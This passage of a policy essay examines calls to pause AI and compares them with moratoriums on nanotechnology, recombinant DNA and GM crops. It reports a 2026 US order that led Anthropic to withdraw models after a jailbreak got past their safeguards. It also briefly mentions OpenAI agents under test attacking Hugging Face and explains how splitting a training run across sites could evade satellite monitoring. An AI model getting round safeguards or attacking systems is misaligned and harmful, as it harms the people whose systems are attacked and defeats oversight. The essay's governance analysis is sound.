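In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop two AI models already in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Three days after the public release, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

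CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration it had seen, the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it complied. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July,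 19 days after the order.

The case shows that a government can take a frontier model away from its users within hours. This was possible because Anthropic was under American jurisdiction and ran the models on computers it could control, so it could switch them off for every customer at once. Officials were controlling the finished product on the market, as regulators could with nanotechnology.

The order does not prove that a government can stop training everywhere, or even at one company. Anthropic could still train its next model throughout those 19 days, and the order did not apply to other laboratories in the United States or abroad. Controlling releases also comes too late to prevent some dangers. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face the following month.

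The directive's legal basis was also weak. Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or said what law it relies on, and that an executive order signed a week earlier expressly stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Of the forty laws and other instruments on AI that Perez examined from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains when the system may start again. Several proposed moratoriums on nanotechnology and AI had the same omission.

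### What chip controls would miss

A halt to chip production would leave the 20.2 million existing chips in use, and a developer could make a training run harder to find by spreading it across several sites. If the 32,000-chip run were divided among ten sites, each would draw about 3.2 megawatts, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. The sites would have to exchange data over slower connections, which wastes some computing power, but researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. Better algorithms would also make hiding easier. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a run that now takes 32,000 chips would take about 3,600 in two years.

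Smugglers already evade export controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in working clusters, they could carry out four runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

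*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that investigators can find some smuggling routes by looking for unusual patterns in trade data. Smuggling would also be less of a problem under a joint US-Chinese agreement, because smugglers now have to avoid only American officials and would then have to avoid Chinese officials too.

China's own chipmakers are a more lasting problem. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC, the largest of them, earned 5.4% of global revenue from making chips for other companies, compared with TSMC's 72.5%. SMIC's revenue rose by a fifth in one quarter, although much of the increase came from ordinary chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, raised its share of the general memory market from 4% to 10% in a year, but Counterpoint Research does not list it among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

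China therefore still lacks strong suppliers at the steps that matter most for AI, but export controls give it a reason to develop them. The controls have also encouraged it to get more out of limited computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive" even with far less computing power. If the United States relies heavily on the chokepoint now, it may have less leverage in a later emergency.

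Chip controls also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. OpenRouter may not represent the whole market, but its usage shows that many users would keep their models even if every company stopped new training.

Users can also train a published model further, which takes much less compute than making a new one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one draft international agreement would prohibit further training above 10²³ operations. Thirty-two H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days, and satellite images would not reveal them.

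### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

When Dan Hendrycks proposed an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs, Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, 2026).

The AI researcher Nora Belrose had made a related argument in 2023. Belrose doubted that countries would ever agree to a worldwide pause, and thought it would do more harm than good if they did. An institution strong enough to enforce it everywhere might become a permanent global tyranny, which Belrose considered an existential catastrophe in itself. Belrose also expected enforcement to get harder each year as chips got cheaper, and expected illegal laboratories to operate inside the countries that had paused, using computers abroad.

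The amount of surveillance a pause needs depends on the size of the training runs it forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. The true number is probably higher, but monitoring them would still resemble inspecting nuclear plants more than surveilling a population, because clusters of 32,000 accelerators are not kept in private homes. Under AI Frontiers' plan, close monitoring would fall on employees of frontier laboratories, most of whom already have their screens and keystrokes recorded by their employers.

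The objection is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, because inspectors would have to watch more places as the clusters needed for training shrink. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of electricity. The draft agreement to limit further training would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work, which is close to what Hodak described and to the supervision of scientists that Joy thought relinquishment would require.

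Belrose also objected that most pause proposals would stop training but let chips keep improving. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would grow sixteenfold in a decade. Developers would then have much more powerful hardware when the pause ended, and AI might advance in a sudden jump that left no time to correct mistakes. At the same rate, a six-month pause would add only about 15%, so this too is mainly an objection to long pauses. Limits on chip production, like those in the pause button design, would reduce the jump but extend the restrictions to another industry.

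A pause might not need a world government. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons under bilateral treaties, without a higher authority in charge. The United States and China could monitor each other in the same way and use their influence over chip supplies to deal with other countries. Those countries might reasonably see this as domination by two powers instead of one. If chips worked only with a licence from Washington or Beijing, either government could threaten to shut down computers that foreign hospitals or banks relied on.

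The June withdrawal gives some support to this fear, since American officials cut off users around the world without publishing their reasons. In its June statement, Anthropic asked for a "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" process set out in law. Courts could hold an American agency to such a law, but no court could enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so each government would probably insist on a right to leave. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate intermediate-range missiles allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019.

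## Did the failed calls change anything?

No government imposed a general halt, but several took smaller steps in the years after each call. The timing is only weak evidence that a call led to those steps, since the same events may have prompted both. Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the call, but it probably mattered if officials cited it when they acted, or if their measure closely matches the demand and nothing else explains it.

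### How nanoparticle risk became respectable

Others warned about nanomaterials before the ETC Group did. In January 2002 the insurance company Munich Re published a report on nanotechnology's risks, and in March scientists from Rice University told the US Environmental Protection Agency that engineered nanomaterials might build up in the body. Rip and Van Amerom, in *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, found that Munich Re's report got very little response, and that the debate first gained a focus when the ETC Group demanded a halt that summer. The demand gave people a specific action to attack or defend.

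At least one insider gave the group some credit at the time. Kevin Ausman, who ran operations for a nanotechnology centre at Rice, called it "the first nonscientific group" to address the toxicity of nanomaterials, but he was dismayed that it also warned about dangers he considered science fiction (Taipei Times, 2003).

Most promoters of nanotechnology at first denied that it carried any risk. Rip and Van Amerom think this changed for good in May 2004, when the insurer Swiss Re compared nanotubes with asbestos. They argue that the same report would have had little effect two years earlier, as the experience of another insurer, Munich Re, suggests. The moratorium calls helped change how such warnings were received, but so did Eva Oberdörster's fish experiment and Prince Charles's reported worries, which contributed to the British government's decision to commission the academies' study.

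Funding for safety research increased after the moratorium calls. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) shows that US federal spending on the environmental, health and safety aspects of nanotechnology rose from $48.3 million in 2007, the first year with a separate figure, to $109.9 million in 2012. The total nanotechnology budget grew by only 30% in that time, so the share for safety rose from 3.4% to 5.9%. It was about 6.6% in 2015, although officials had reorganised the budget categories by then.

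The ETC Group's part in this increase was indirect at most. Vicki Colvin and other scientists who did not want a moratorium had asked Congress for the same research. By 2005 Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee, was also asking for more, arguing that government, industry and environmentalists agreed about it. The research also met only half of the group's demand, because the group wanted companies to wait for the results before selling anything new.

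### Voluntary reports and binding rules

Britain's environment department, DEFRA, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for engineered nanomaterials in September 2006. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from universities, with no new ones that quarter. CSEP Library (2009), the blog of an ethics library in Chicago, put the total at 11 in the next quarterly report. The EPA's scheme in the United States did somewhat better. It had heard from 29 companies or trade associations by December 2008, and the first 16 reported on 91 materials.

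In 2013 France began requiring reports from anyone who made, imported or distributed more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year. It received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The British count was probably low more because firms could ignore the request than because there were few nanomaterials to report.

The British scheme can be linked to the moratorium calls only through several steps. The calls contributed to a public argument, the argument led to the academies' study, and the study committed ministers to doing something about the gaps in knowledge. Rip and Van Amerom describe voluntary reporting as one way for officials to act when they accepted the need for caution but did not yet know what to regulate.

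The European Union's cosmetics law of 2009 came closer to what campaigners had wanted. Since July 2013 manufacturers have had to put "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial in the ingredient list. They must also notify the European Commission six months before selling a product that contains one, unless the ingredient already needs approval, as sunscreen filters do. The European Parliament added these rules to the Commission's draft of February 2008, which had no special rules for nanomaterials. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning about these products since 2006, and in 2004 the academies had recommended assessing such ingredients individually.

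This is fairly good evidence that campaigners influenced the law, but the law did not impose a moratorium. Companies kept selling the sunscreens. In 2016 the EU authorised nanoscale zinc oxide and titanium dioxide as sunscreen filters, at up to 25% of the product, except in sprays and other products that people might inhale.

EU chemicals law took longer to change. REACH, the main regulation, had no specific rules for nanomaterials when it came into force in 2007. Since 2020, companies that register a chemical have had to describe its nanoscale forms and supply safety information about them. By then regulators had spent more than a decade reviewing the subject, so it is hard to tell whether a moratorium call made in 2002 had any separate influence.

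The EU's 2022 ban on titanium dioxide as a food additive probably has only a weak connection to the ETC Group's campaign, although the group had used the same substance as an example of regulatory failure in 2002. Food companies used the additive (E171) to whiten sweets and sauces. In 2017 French researchers reported that it caused early precancerous growths in the colons of some rats. France suspended its use from 2020, and in May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. Campaigners had pressed for the French suspension, but they used evidence that did not exist in 2002. At most half of the particles in E171 are nanosized, and the ban covers the additive regardless of particle size but does not apply to sunscreen.

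### The retreat from "nano"

The dispute also had effects the campaigners did not want. Firms had once used "nano" as a selling point. Rip and Van Amerom report that as attention to the risks grew, some firms removed the word from their labels and others dropped products containing nanomaterials. The firms feared that a scandal over one "nano" product would damage all the others, as nearly happened with Magic Nano. When a firm removed the word but kept the nanomaterials, its customers knew less about what they were buying.

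Food companies said little about their plans, and in January 2010 a House of Lords committee criticised them for not publishing or discussing their research. According to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee criticises food industry over nanotechnologies* (2010), the committee thought the companies were right to worry about a bad public reaction but were responding unhelpfully. The industry's reply, Food Manufacture's *We are nano sensible* (2010), called the criticism "unnecessarily harsh" and said that firms had spoken openly with regulators and learned from earlier failures to introduce new technologies. Those failures presumably included genetically modified food, so companies might have been cautious about publicity even if nobody had called for a nanotechnology moratorium.

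Some campaigners came to regret focusing on the word "nanotechnology". The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished the organisation had worried less about the "ology" and more about which things were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said.

Molecular manufacturing lost more standing than the word "nanotechnology" did. The House version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, for a timetable and a research agenda. Nanoscientists protested, and the final Act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew to be possible. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, said that Congress had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The resulting National Research Council report, published in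 2006, did consider Drexler's proposals, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve.

It is unclear how much the calls for a halt contributed to Drexler's exclusion. Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, have connected the attacks on him with scientists' need to avoid Bill Joy's conclusion that some research should stop. Rip and Van Amerom give more weight to competition for money. The exclusion began in earnest after the National Nanotechnology Initiative had secured its funding in 2000, and Richard Smalley's objections were mainly about chemistry. But grey goo gave Drexler's opponents a moral argument as well as a technical one. Drexler's idea later returned in a different form when, in 2007, a British research council granted £2.5 million to scientists who hoped to build materials molecule by molecule.

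### Engagement or restraint?

In The Conversation in 2023, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley gave a favourable account of what happened instead of a moratorium. They argued that people in nanotechnology feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and laid the foundations for the field to thrive by listening to a wide range of outsiders. Officials, companies, scholars and activists set up joint partnerships and agreed on technical standards, some through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The 2003 Act wrote broad participation into American law.

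They complained that AI had nothing comparable. The White House was mainly consulting the chief executives of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They argued that people who do not understand how a technology works can often understand its implications, and that developers who leave them out risk losing public trust.

Maynard co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knows this history well but is partly judging his own work. He was less satisfied at the time. *Nanotechnology* (2008), a news release about a commentary he wrote with Steffen Hansen and others, quotes Hansen's complaint that "stakeholders and the public are not being fully engaged". Maynard added that there was still a chance to get nanotechnology right, but that "we are not there yet."

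It is also uncertain whether there was a backlash to avoid. Most people had barely heard of nanotechnology, and Rip and Van Amerom suggest that scientists feared public alarm more than the public feared nanotechnology.

Some critics thought engagement had replaced restraint. In July 2005 the ETC Group complained that governments, industry and scientific institutions were settling codes of conduct and standards "behind the scenes", and wrote that "Social policy is being replaced by science policy." A report on nanotechnology's ethics on the Pew Charitable Trusts website lists "The Point Is to Secure Public Acceptance" among three misconceptions about the subject, which suggests that others had noticed people treating consultation as public relations.

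Both accounts may be right. The meetings probably produced better standards and safety research, and probably also made a halt seem less necessary. But a consultation restrains a technology only if it can lead somebody to delay or refuse a product. Few of the nanotechnology forums could do that, whereas the European cosmetics law gave regulators that power.

### What followed the 2023 letter

The clearest effect of the AI pause letter was in the European Parliament. *Europe gets a bit more concerned about AI* says the letter prompted 12 members to publish their own in April 2023. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on principles for very powerful AI. According to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*, one of the 12, Dragos Tudorache, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily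 alarmist" but also "another signal" that the subject needed attention. However, the members' letter, as quoted in The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*, gives the rapid progress and spread of powerful AI as the reason for writing. They might have written something similar after the release of GPT-4 even without the pause letter.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the summit at Bletchley Park in England where world leaders and officials met that November. On 29 March, a week after the date on the pause letter, his government had published plans to regulate AI lightly through existing agencies. He announced the summit on 7 June. Between those dates, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street, and hundreds of experts and executives signed the statement on extinction. The pause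 letter may have helped change the government's mind, but so may any of these events.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the summit. The British one grew out of a taskforce the government had created in April with £100 million. Both institutes test highly capable models, but neither can forbid a company to train or release a model, so they are not the regulators the letter's signatories had asked for.

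California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws can be traced more clearly to a different failed proposal, California's SB 1047, than to the pause letter. SB 1047 was a stronger bill, passed by the legislature in 2024, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on it for SB 53. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to the Californian law. The pause letter has no obvious place in this sequence, although it may have made legislators more willing to consider the subject.

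By September 2026 leaders at the United Nations were talking about slowing AI down. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and that 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme. Aguirre, whose institute published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted governments to go further. He wanted them to license AI systems before development and release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt recursive self-improvement. Most of these measures would be permanent regulation rather than a temporary pause. The attack on Hugging Face that summer explains the leaders' alarm better than the 2023 letter, which was by then more than three years old.

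### The radical flank effect

People who make an extreme demand sometimes hope it will help others win a moderate one. Sociologists call such help the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines introduced the term in the 1980s, after finding that donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose as more militant groups became prominent. The effect can also be negative, if the radicals discredit everyone on their side. Tudorache's reaction to the pause letter fits the positive version, since he rejected the pause but asked for a summit.

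Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the second, participants first read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The researchers separately varied whether the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

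Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 on a 100-point scale when participants had first read about a group that used violent tactics, and 69.3 when that first group was peaceful. The first group's aims made no detectable difference. An experiment on animal rights gave a similar result for support. The effect of tactics was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The design may also have exaggerated the effect, because reading about one group straight after the other makes a contrast easier to see.

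These results give little support to the idea that a bold demand helps moderates. The ETC Group and the signatories of the pause letter made bold demands, but pursued them by publishing reports and collecting signatures. In the experiments, bolder demands did not raise support for the moderate group and made the radical group less popular. However, Simpson and colleagues measured public opinion, not bargaining. A minister facing a demand for a total halt may offer a more limited rule to relieve the pressure, whatever the public thinks of the people demanding the halt.

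In 2011, extremists campaigning against nanotechnology researchers injured two academics in Mexico with a parcel bomb. The EU had adopted its cosmetics law two years earlier, so the violence cannot have helped to produce it.

Opponents can also treat moderates and radicals alike. In a July 2003 report, Greenpeace's British branch showed interest in nanotechnology's possibilities and did not call for a moratorium, though it said one might become necessary if industry did not invest more in risk research. This position was milder than the ETC Group's, but Rip and Van Amerom record that Modzelewski called it "industrial terrorism" and that Boehlert responded that there would always be "people on the extreme". By the time Boehlert asked for more risk research two years later, toxicologists and insurers had changed the debate.

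Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, had a different objection to the AI letter, telling TUM (2023) that it "consumes much attention which would be better directed to other issues". He agreed that probably nobody knew how to make extremely powerful AI reliably harmless, but he thought a pause would not help and that nobody could enforce one worldwide. Legislators who spend a month debating a pause have less time for rules that might pass. But the 12 members of the European Parliament used the attention the letter drew for a proposal of their own.

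## How much can one failed case teach?

The nanotechnology campaigners faced five obstacles at once: a vague target, outsider status, little evidence of harm, many rival countries and no scarce material to ration. Any one of these obstacles, or any combination of them, might explain why the calls failed. That gives 31 possible explanations (2⁵ − 1), and because the campaigners faced all five obstacles, the failure fits each explanation equally well.

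Other cases can rule some of these out, especially calls that succeeded despite the same obstacles.

### Calls that succeeded

In 1972 biologists published the first successful experiments in joining genes from different sources, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type would give bacteria a kind of resistance gene they did not already have, and the other would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve past moratoriums and found this one highly effective.

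Some researchers thought the committee was exaggerating the danger, but all of them complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975 lifted most of it and adopted safety measures that varied with the risk of each experiment. Biologists have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments in laboratories without a hazardous incident.

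Scientists can't always restrain one another this well. *Trust in Science* describes how biologists took similar steps over the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They held informal talks, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then held a larger conference. Even so, in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

Research on dangerous viruses stopped twice. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The following January, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. Critics complained that the researchers had spent the time justifying themselves. After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS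 viruses more dangerous. Officials expected the funding pause to last about a year, but it lasted more than three, until December 2017. According to Herzog and Parson, it affected only about two dozen experiments.

Outsiders stopped SCoPEx, a Harvard University project to study whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. In 2021 the researchers planned a test flight over northern Sweden that would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and in 2024 the university abandoned the project.

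In June 1999, twelve member states of the European Union announced that they would suspend approvals of genetically modified crops, a much more valuable technology, until the EU adopted stricter rules. The suspension lasted nearly five years, although the EU's official position is that there was never a moratorium.

The crop case is the most useful comparison with nanotechnology. Outsiders led the campaign, scientific reviews found the crops about as safe as conventional ones, and American farmers kept planting them. If governments adopted a moratorium anyway, those three obstacles can't be enough, alone or together, to defeat a call for one. That eliminates seven of the 31 explanations and leaves 24. This count is right only if an obstacle has the same force wherever it occurs, which is doubtful, since falling behind in AI matters more to a country than falling behind in maize.

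The crop case also suggests a factor missing from the list of five, which is whether anyone already had the power to block the work. Companies needed official approval before they could sell a new modified crop in Europe, so governments could impose a moratorium by approving nothing. The US government could stop virus research by withholding money, and SCoPEx had to satisfy an advisory committee. Hardly anyone in 2003 needed permission to make a nanoparticle, and no American company needs it today to start training a model. This difference might explain as much as any of the original five.

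### Four calls compared

The table compares the recombinant DNA pause with the three calls for restraint that did not produce a general moratorium.

| | Nanotechnology, 2003 | AI, 2023 | AI, 2026 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How widely the callers defined the target** | Very widely, from sunscreen to machines nobody had built | One activity, training, but with no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" | Varies; compute is measurable, AI-assisted research much less so | Two types of experiment |
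| **Who asked** | Campaign groups and a computer scientist from outside the field | Prominent researchers, but not the heads of the leading laboratories | Heads and employees of leading laboratories, mostly for pacing | Leading biologists in the field |
| **What harm they could show** | Almost none | Everyday harms, but few of the kind they feared most | Break-ins by AI agents, with no injuries | None |
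| **Whether rivals would go on** | Yes, in more than 30 national programmes | Yes, in the United States and China | Yes, with higher stakes | They could have, but none did |
| **Whether anything scarce could be controlled** | No, except sales of finished products | Advanced chips, but with little preparation for using them to enforce a pause | Advanced chips, with several designs for enforcement | No rare material, but few laboratories had the skills |

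Berg's committee had no more proof of harm than the ETC Group did, so a request for a pause can succeed without it. But the biologists asked for far less. They gave up two types of experiment for seven months, whereas the ETC Group wanted to stop an industry. Calling the biologists' request a success and the nanotechnology campaign a failure is misleading unless we allow for this difference in size. If a small, temporary halt counts as success, AI already has examples, since OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026.

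### Successes that are easy to miss

Studying nanotechnology because the calls failed creates another problem. In failed calls, the callers usually lacked proof of harm, so someone who examined only those cases might conclude that this was why they failed. They would miss the call for a pause on recombinant DNA research, which succeeded even though the scientists behind it also lacked proof of harm.

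Successful restraint is often hard to notice. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they dropped. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that states would have raced to build it if it could.

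Molecular manufacturing may be an example of this. Nobody has built an assembler, and many people have concluded that it is impossible. But Congress also dropped a proposed feasibility study in 2003, and Drexler's work lost its scientific standing. Nobody knows how far researchers would have got with more support. The nanotechnology episode could therefore include a case of restraint, although the calls for a moratorium did not directly cause it.

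Maas's list has the opposite bias, because it contains only examples of delay or restraint. It can't be used to calculate a success rate, since it leaves out failed attempts to stop a technology. Maas also found that states gave up technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution was in charge, and when the public disliked the technology. In 2022 Maas thought these conditions were weak or absent in AI. Public unease has grown since then, but so have the profits from selling each new model.

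Charlie Harrison, who researched protest movements on a 2023 fellowship, tried to estimate how much protests had contributed to several cases of restraint. Harrison measured their influence as the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. The estimates were 30 to 60 percentage points for the SCoPEx cancellation and 30 to 50 for Europe's moratorium on modified crops, but only 1 to 10 for stricter international rules on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If SCoPEx would have had a 20% chance of cancellation without protests, Harrison's estimate means that protests raised it to between 50% and 80%.

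These numbers are personal judgements. Harrison spent about two to four hours on most of the cases and longer on modified crops, and disclosed having joined protests against AI. An earlier version treated each outcome as certain once people had protested, until a reader pointed out that something can happen without having been certain. The estimates are useful as a rough ranking, which suggests protesters had more influence over a single university experiment than over an international agreement. They can't show how often protests work, because Harrison looked mainly at cases where somebody did restrain the technology.

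### Was the danger simply too far away?

Governments may have ignored Bill Joy because the disaster he described was remote. In 1974, by contrast, a biologist with the right materials could have done one of the feared experiments that week. If people act on dangers that are close, the failure of Joy's appeal is weak evidence of how they would respond to a close danger from AI.

The ETC Group's 2002 demand for a moratorium concerned nanoparticles already on sale. Companies were exposing customers to them every day, though the harm was unproven, and the group still did not get its moratorium. A lack of immediate exposure therefore can't fully explain why the nanotechnology moratorium calls failed.

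It is also unclear which kind of danger AI resembles. Dario Amodei expects that AI agents could cause enormous damage within months, while Jensen Huang dismisses such warnings. Someone who agrees with Amodei can reasonably set Joy's failure aside, but someone who agrees with Huang will see Amodei as another technologist frightened by a distant technology. Their disagreement is about AI, so studying nanotechnology can't settle it.

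### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Comparing AI at two dates avoids some of these problems, because the technology and many of the people are the same. Between 2023 and 2026, far more insiders began asking for restraint, and AI agents broke into real computer systems. There was still no general moratorium, but that doesn't by itself show that insider support and visible incidents make no difference.

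However, most of the insiders did not ask for a moratorium. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, while Mark Zuckerberg opposed even a coordinated slowdown. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the insiders' request by reporting that staff had urged the US government to slow AI down. The staff had asked in their statement for the government to help develop the means to do so. Nobody knows how governments would respond if the heads of the leading laboratories jointly asked for a halt.

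The insiders got some of what they asked for, mainly from their own companies, but its value is in dispute. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. He thought Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for AI research would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland himself wants a pause. But they show how a delay can set a company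 back six weeks against its competitors and still barely slow the field.

Competition is one explanation for why the larger change did not happen. It was a serious obstacle in 2023 and still is. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that nobody in China was "having the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". Competition could also explain why the American companies have accepted outside evaluators and short delays, which set them back little against their rivals, but no shared limit on speed.

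But other obstacles also lasted from 2023 to 2026. People still hadn't agreed on how to define the activity to stop, and no American law gave an agency clear power to halt a training run. Comparing the two years can't separate the effect of competition from that of anything else that stayed the same. The executives who blame their rivals also earn money by continuing, so their explanation is not independent evidence.

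Another possibility is that too little time has passed. By early December 2026, the attack on Hugging Face was less than five months old. The Berg letter came 13 months after the biologists' first group discussion of recombinant DNA. The halt in federal funding came nearly three years after the bird flu announcement, and the EU adopted its cosmetics law seven years after the ETC Group's first demand. Politicians may already be acting. Berkowitz reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a compulsory pause, and that before the midterm elections legislators saw restricting AI as a way to win votes.

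A rough calculation shows how little five months can reveal. Suppose that a moratorium is equally likely to come in any month after a serious incident, with an average wait of three years. The chance of seeing none in the first five months is then

e^(−5/36) ≈ 87%.

If competition makes a moratorium impossible, the chance of seeing none is 100%. Someone who first gave the two explanations equal odds should now give the competition explanation about a 53% chance, since 1 ÷ (1 + 0.87) ≈ 0.53. After three years without a moratorium, the same calculation would give 73%. The three-year average is only an assumption, but with any average wait of about that length, we can't use the events of late 2026 to distinguish the explanations.

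A delayed moratorium could have the same result as no moratorium. If Amodei is right that the most serious risks are months away, a moratorium that takes three years to arrange will come too late, even if competition eventually allows it.

### Arguing from other technologies

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have faced the same problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of the works reviewed, the philosopher Toby Ord warned that we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise. Others pointed out that the invention of nuclear weapons is a single case and that the surviving records may be biased. Critics of the comparison also stress that AI is software, has many uses and belongs mostly to private companies.

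Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused, partly because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Chips are very different from uranium, but a country that is behind in AI could object to an AI agreement for the same reason. Hatz also thinks old proposals can make people take ambitious new ones more seriously.

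A single case is also enough to disprove a sweeping claim. For example, it isn't true that scientists never stop without proof of harm, because in 1974 they paused some recombinant DNA experiments that hadn't been shown to cause any.

The recombinant DNA pause also has limits as a model for AI. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes that many of the scientists in the 1970s worked together across universities, whereas most AI developers work for private companies. The scientists were also partly trying to head off legislation in Congress. AI companies may have the same motive, but they would lose far more revenue by stopping.

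In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. He thinks the best comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI requires large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could learn most from nuclear controls. If dangerous AI is widely accessible, genetic engineering would be a better guide. Frontier training currently fits the nuclear comparison better, but as the compute needed for a given capability falls, a model that fits it today could fit the genetic engineering comparison within a few years.
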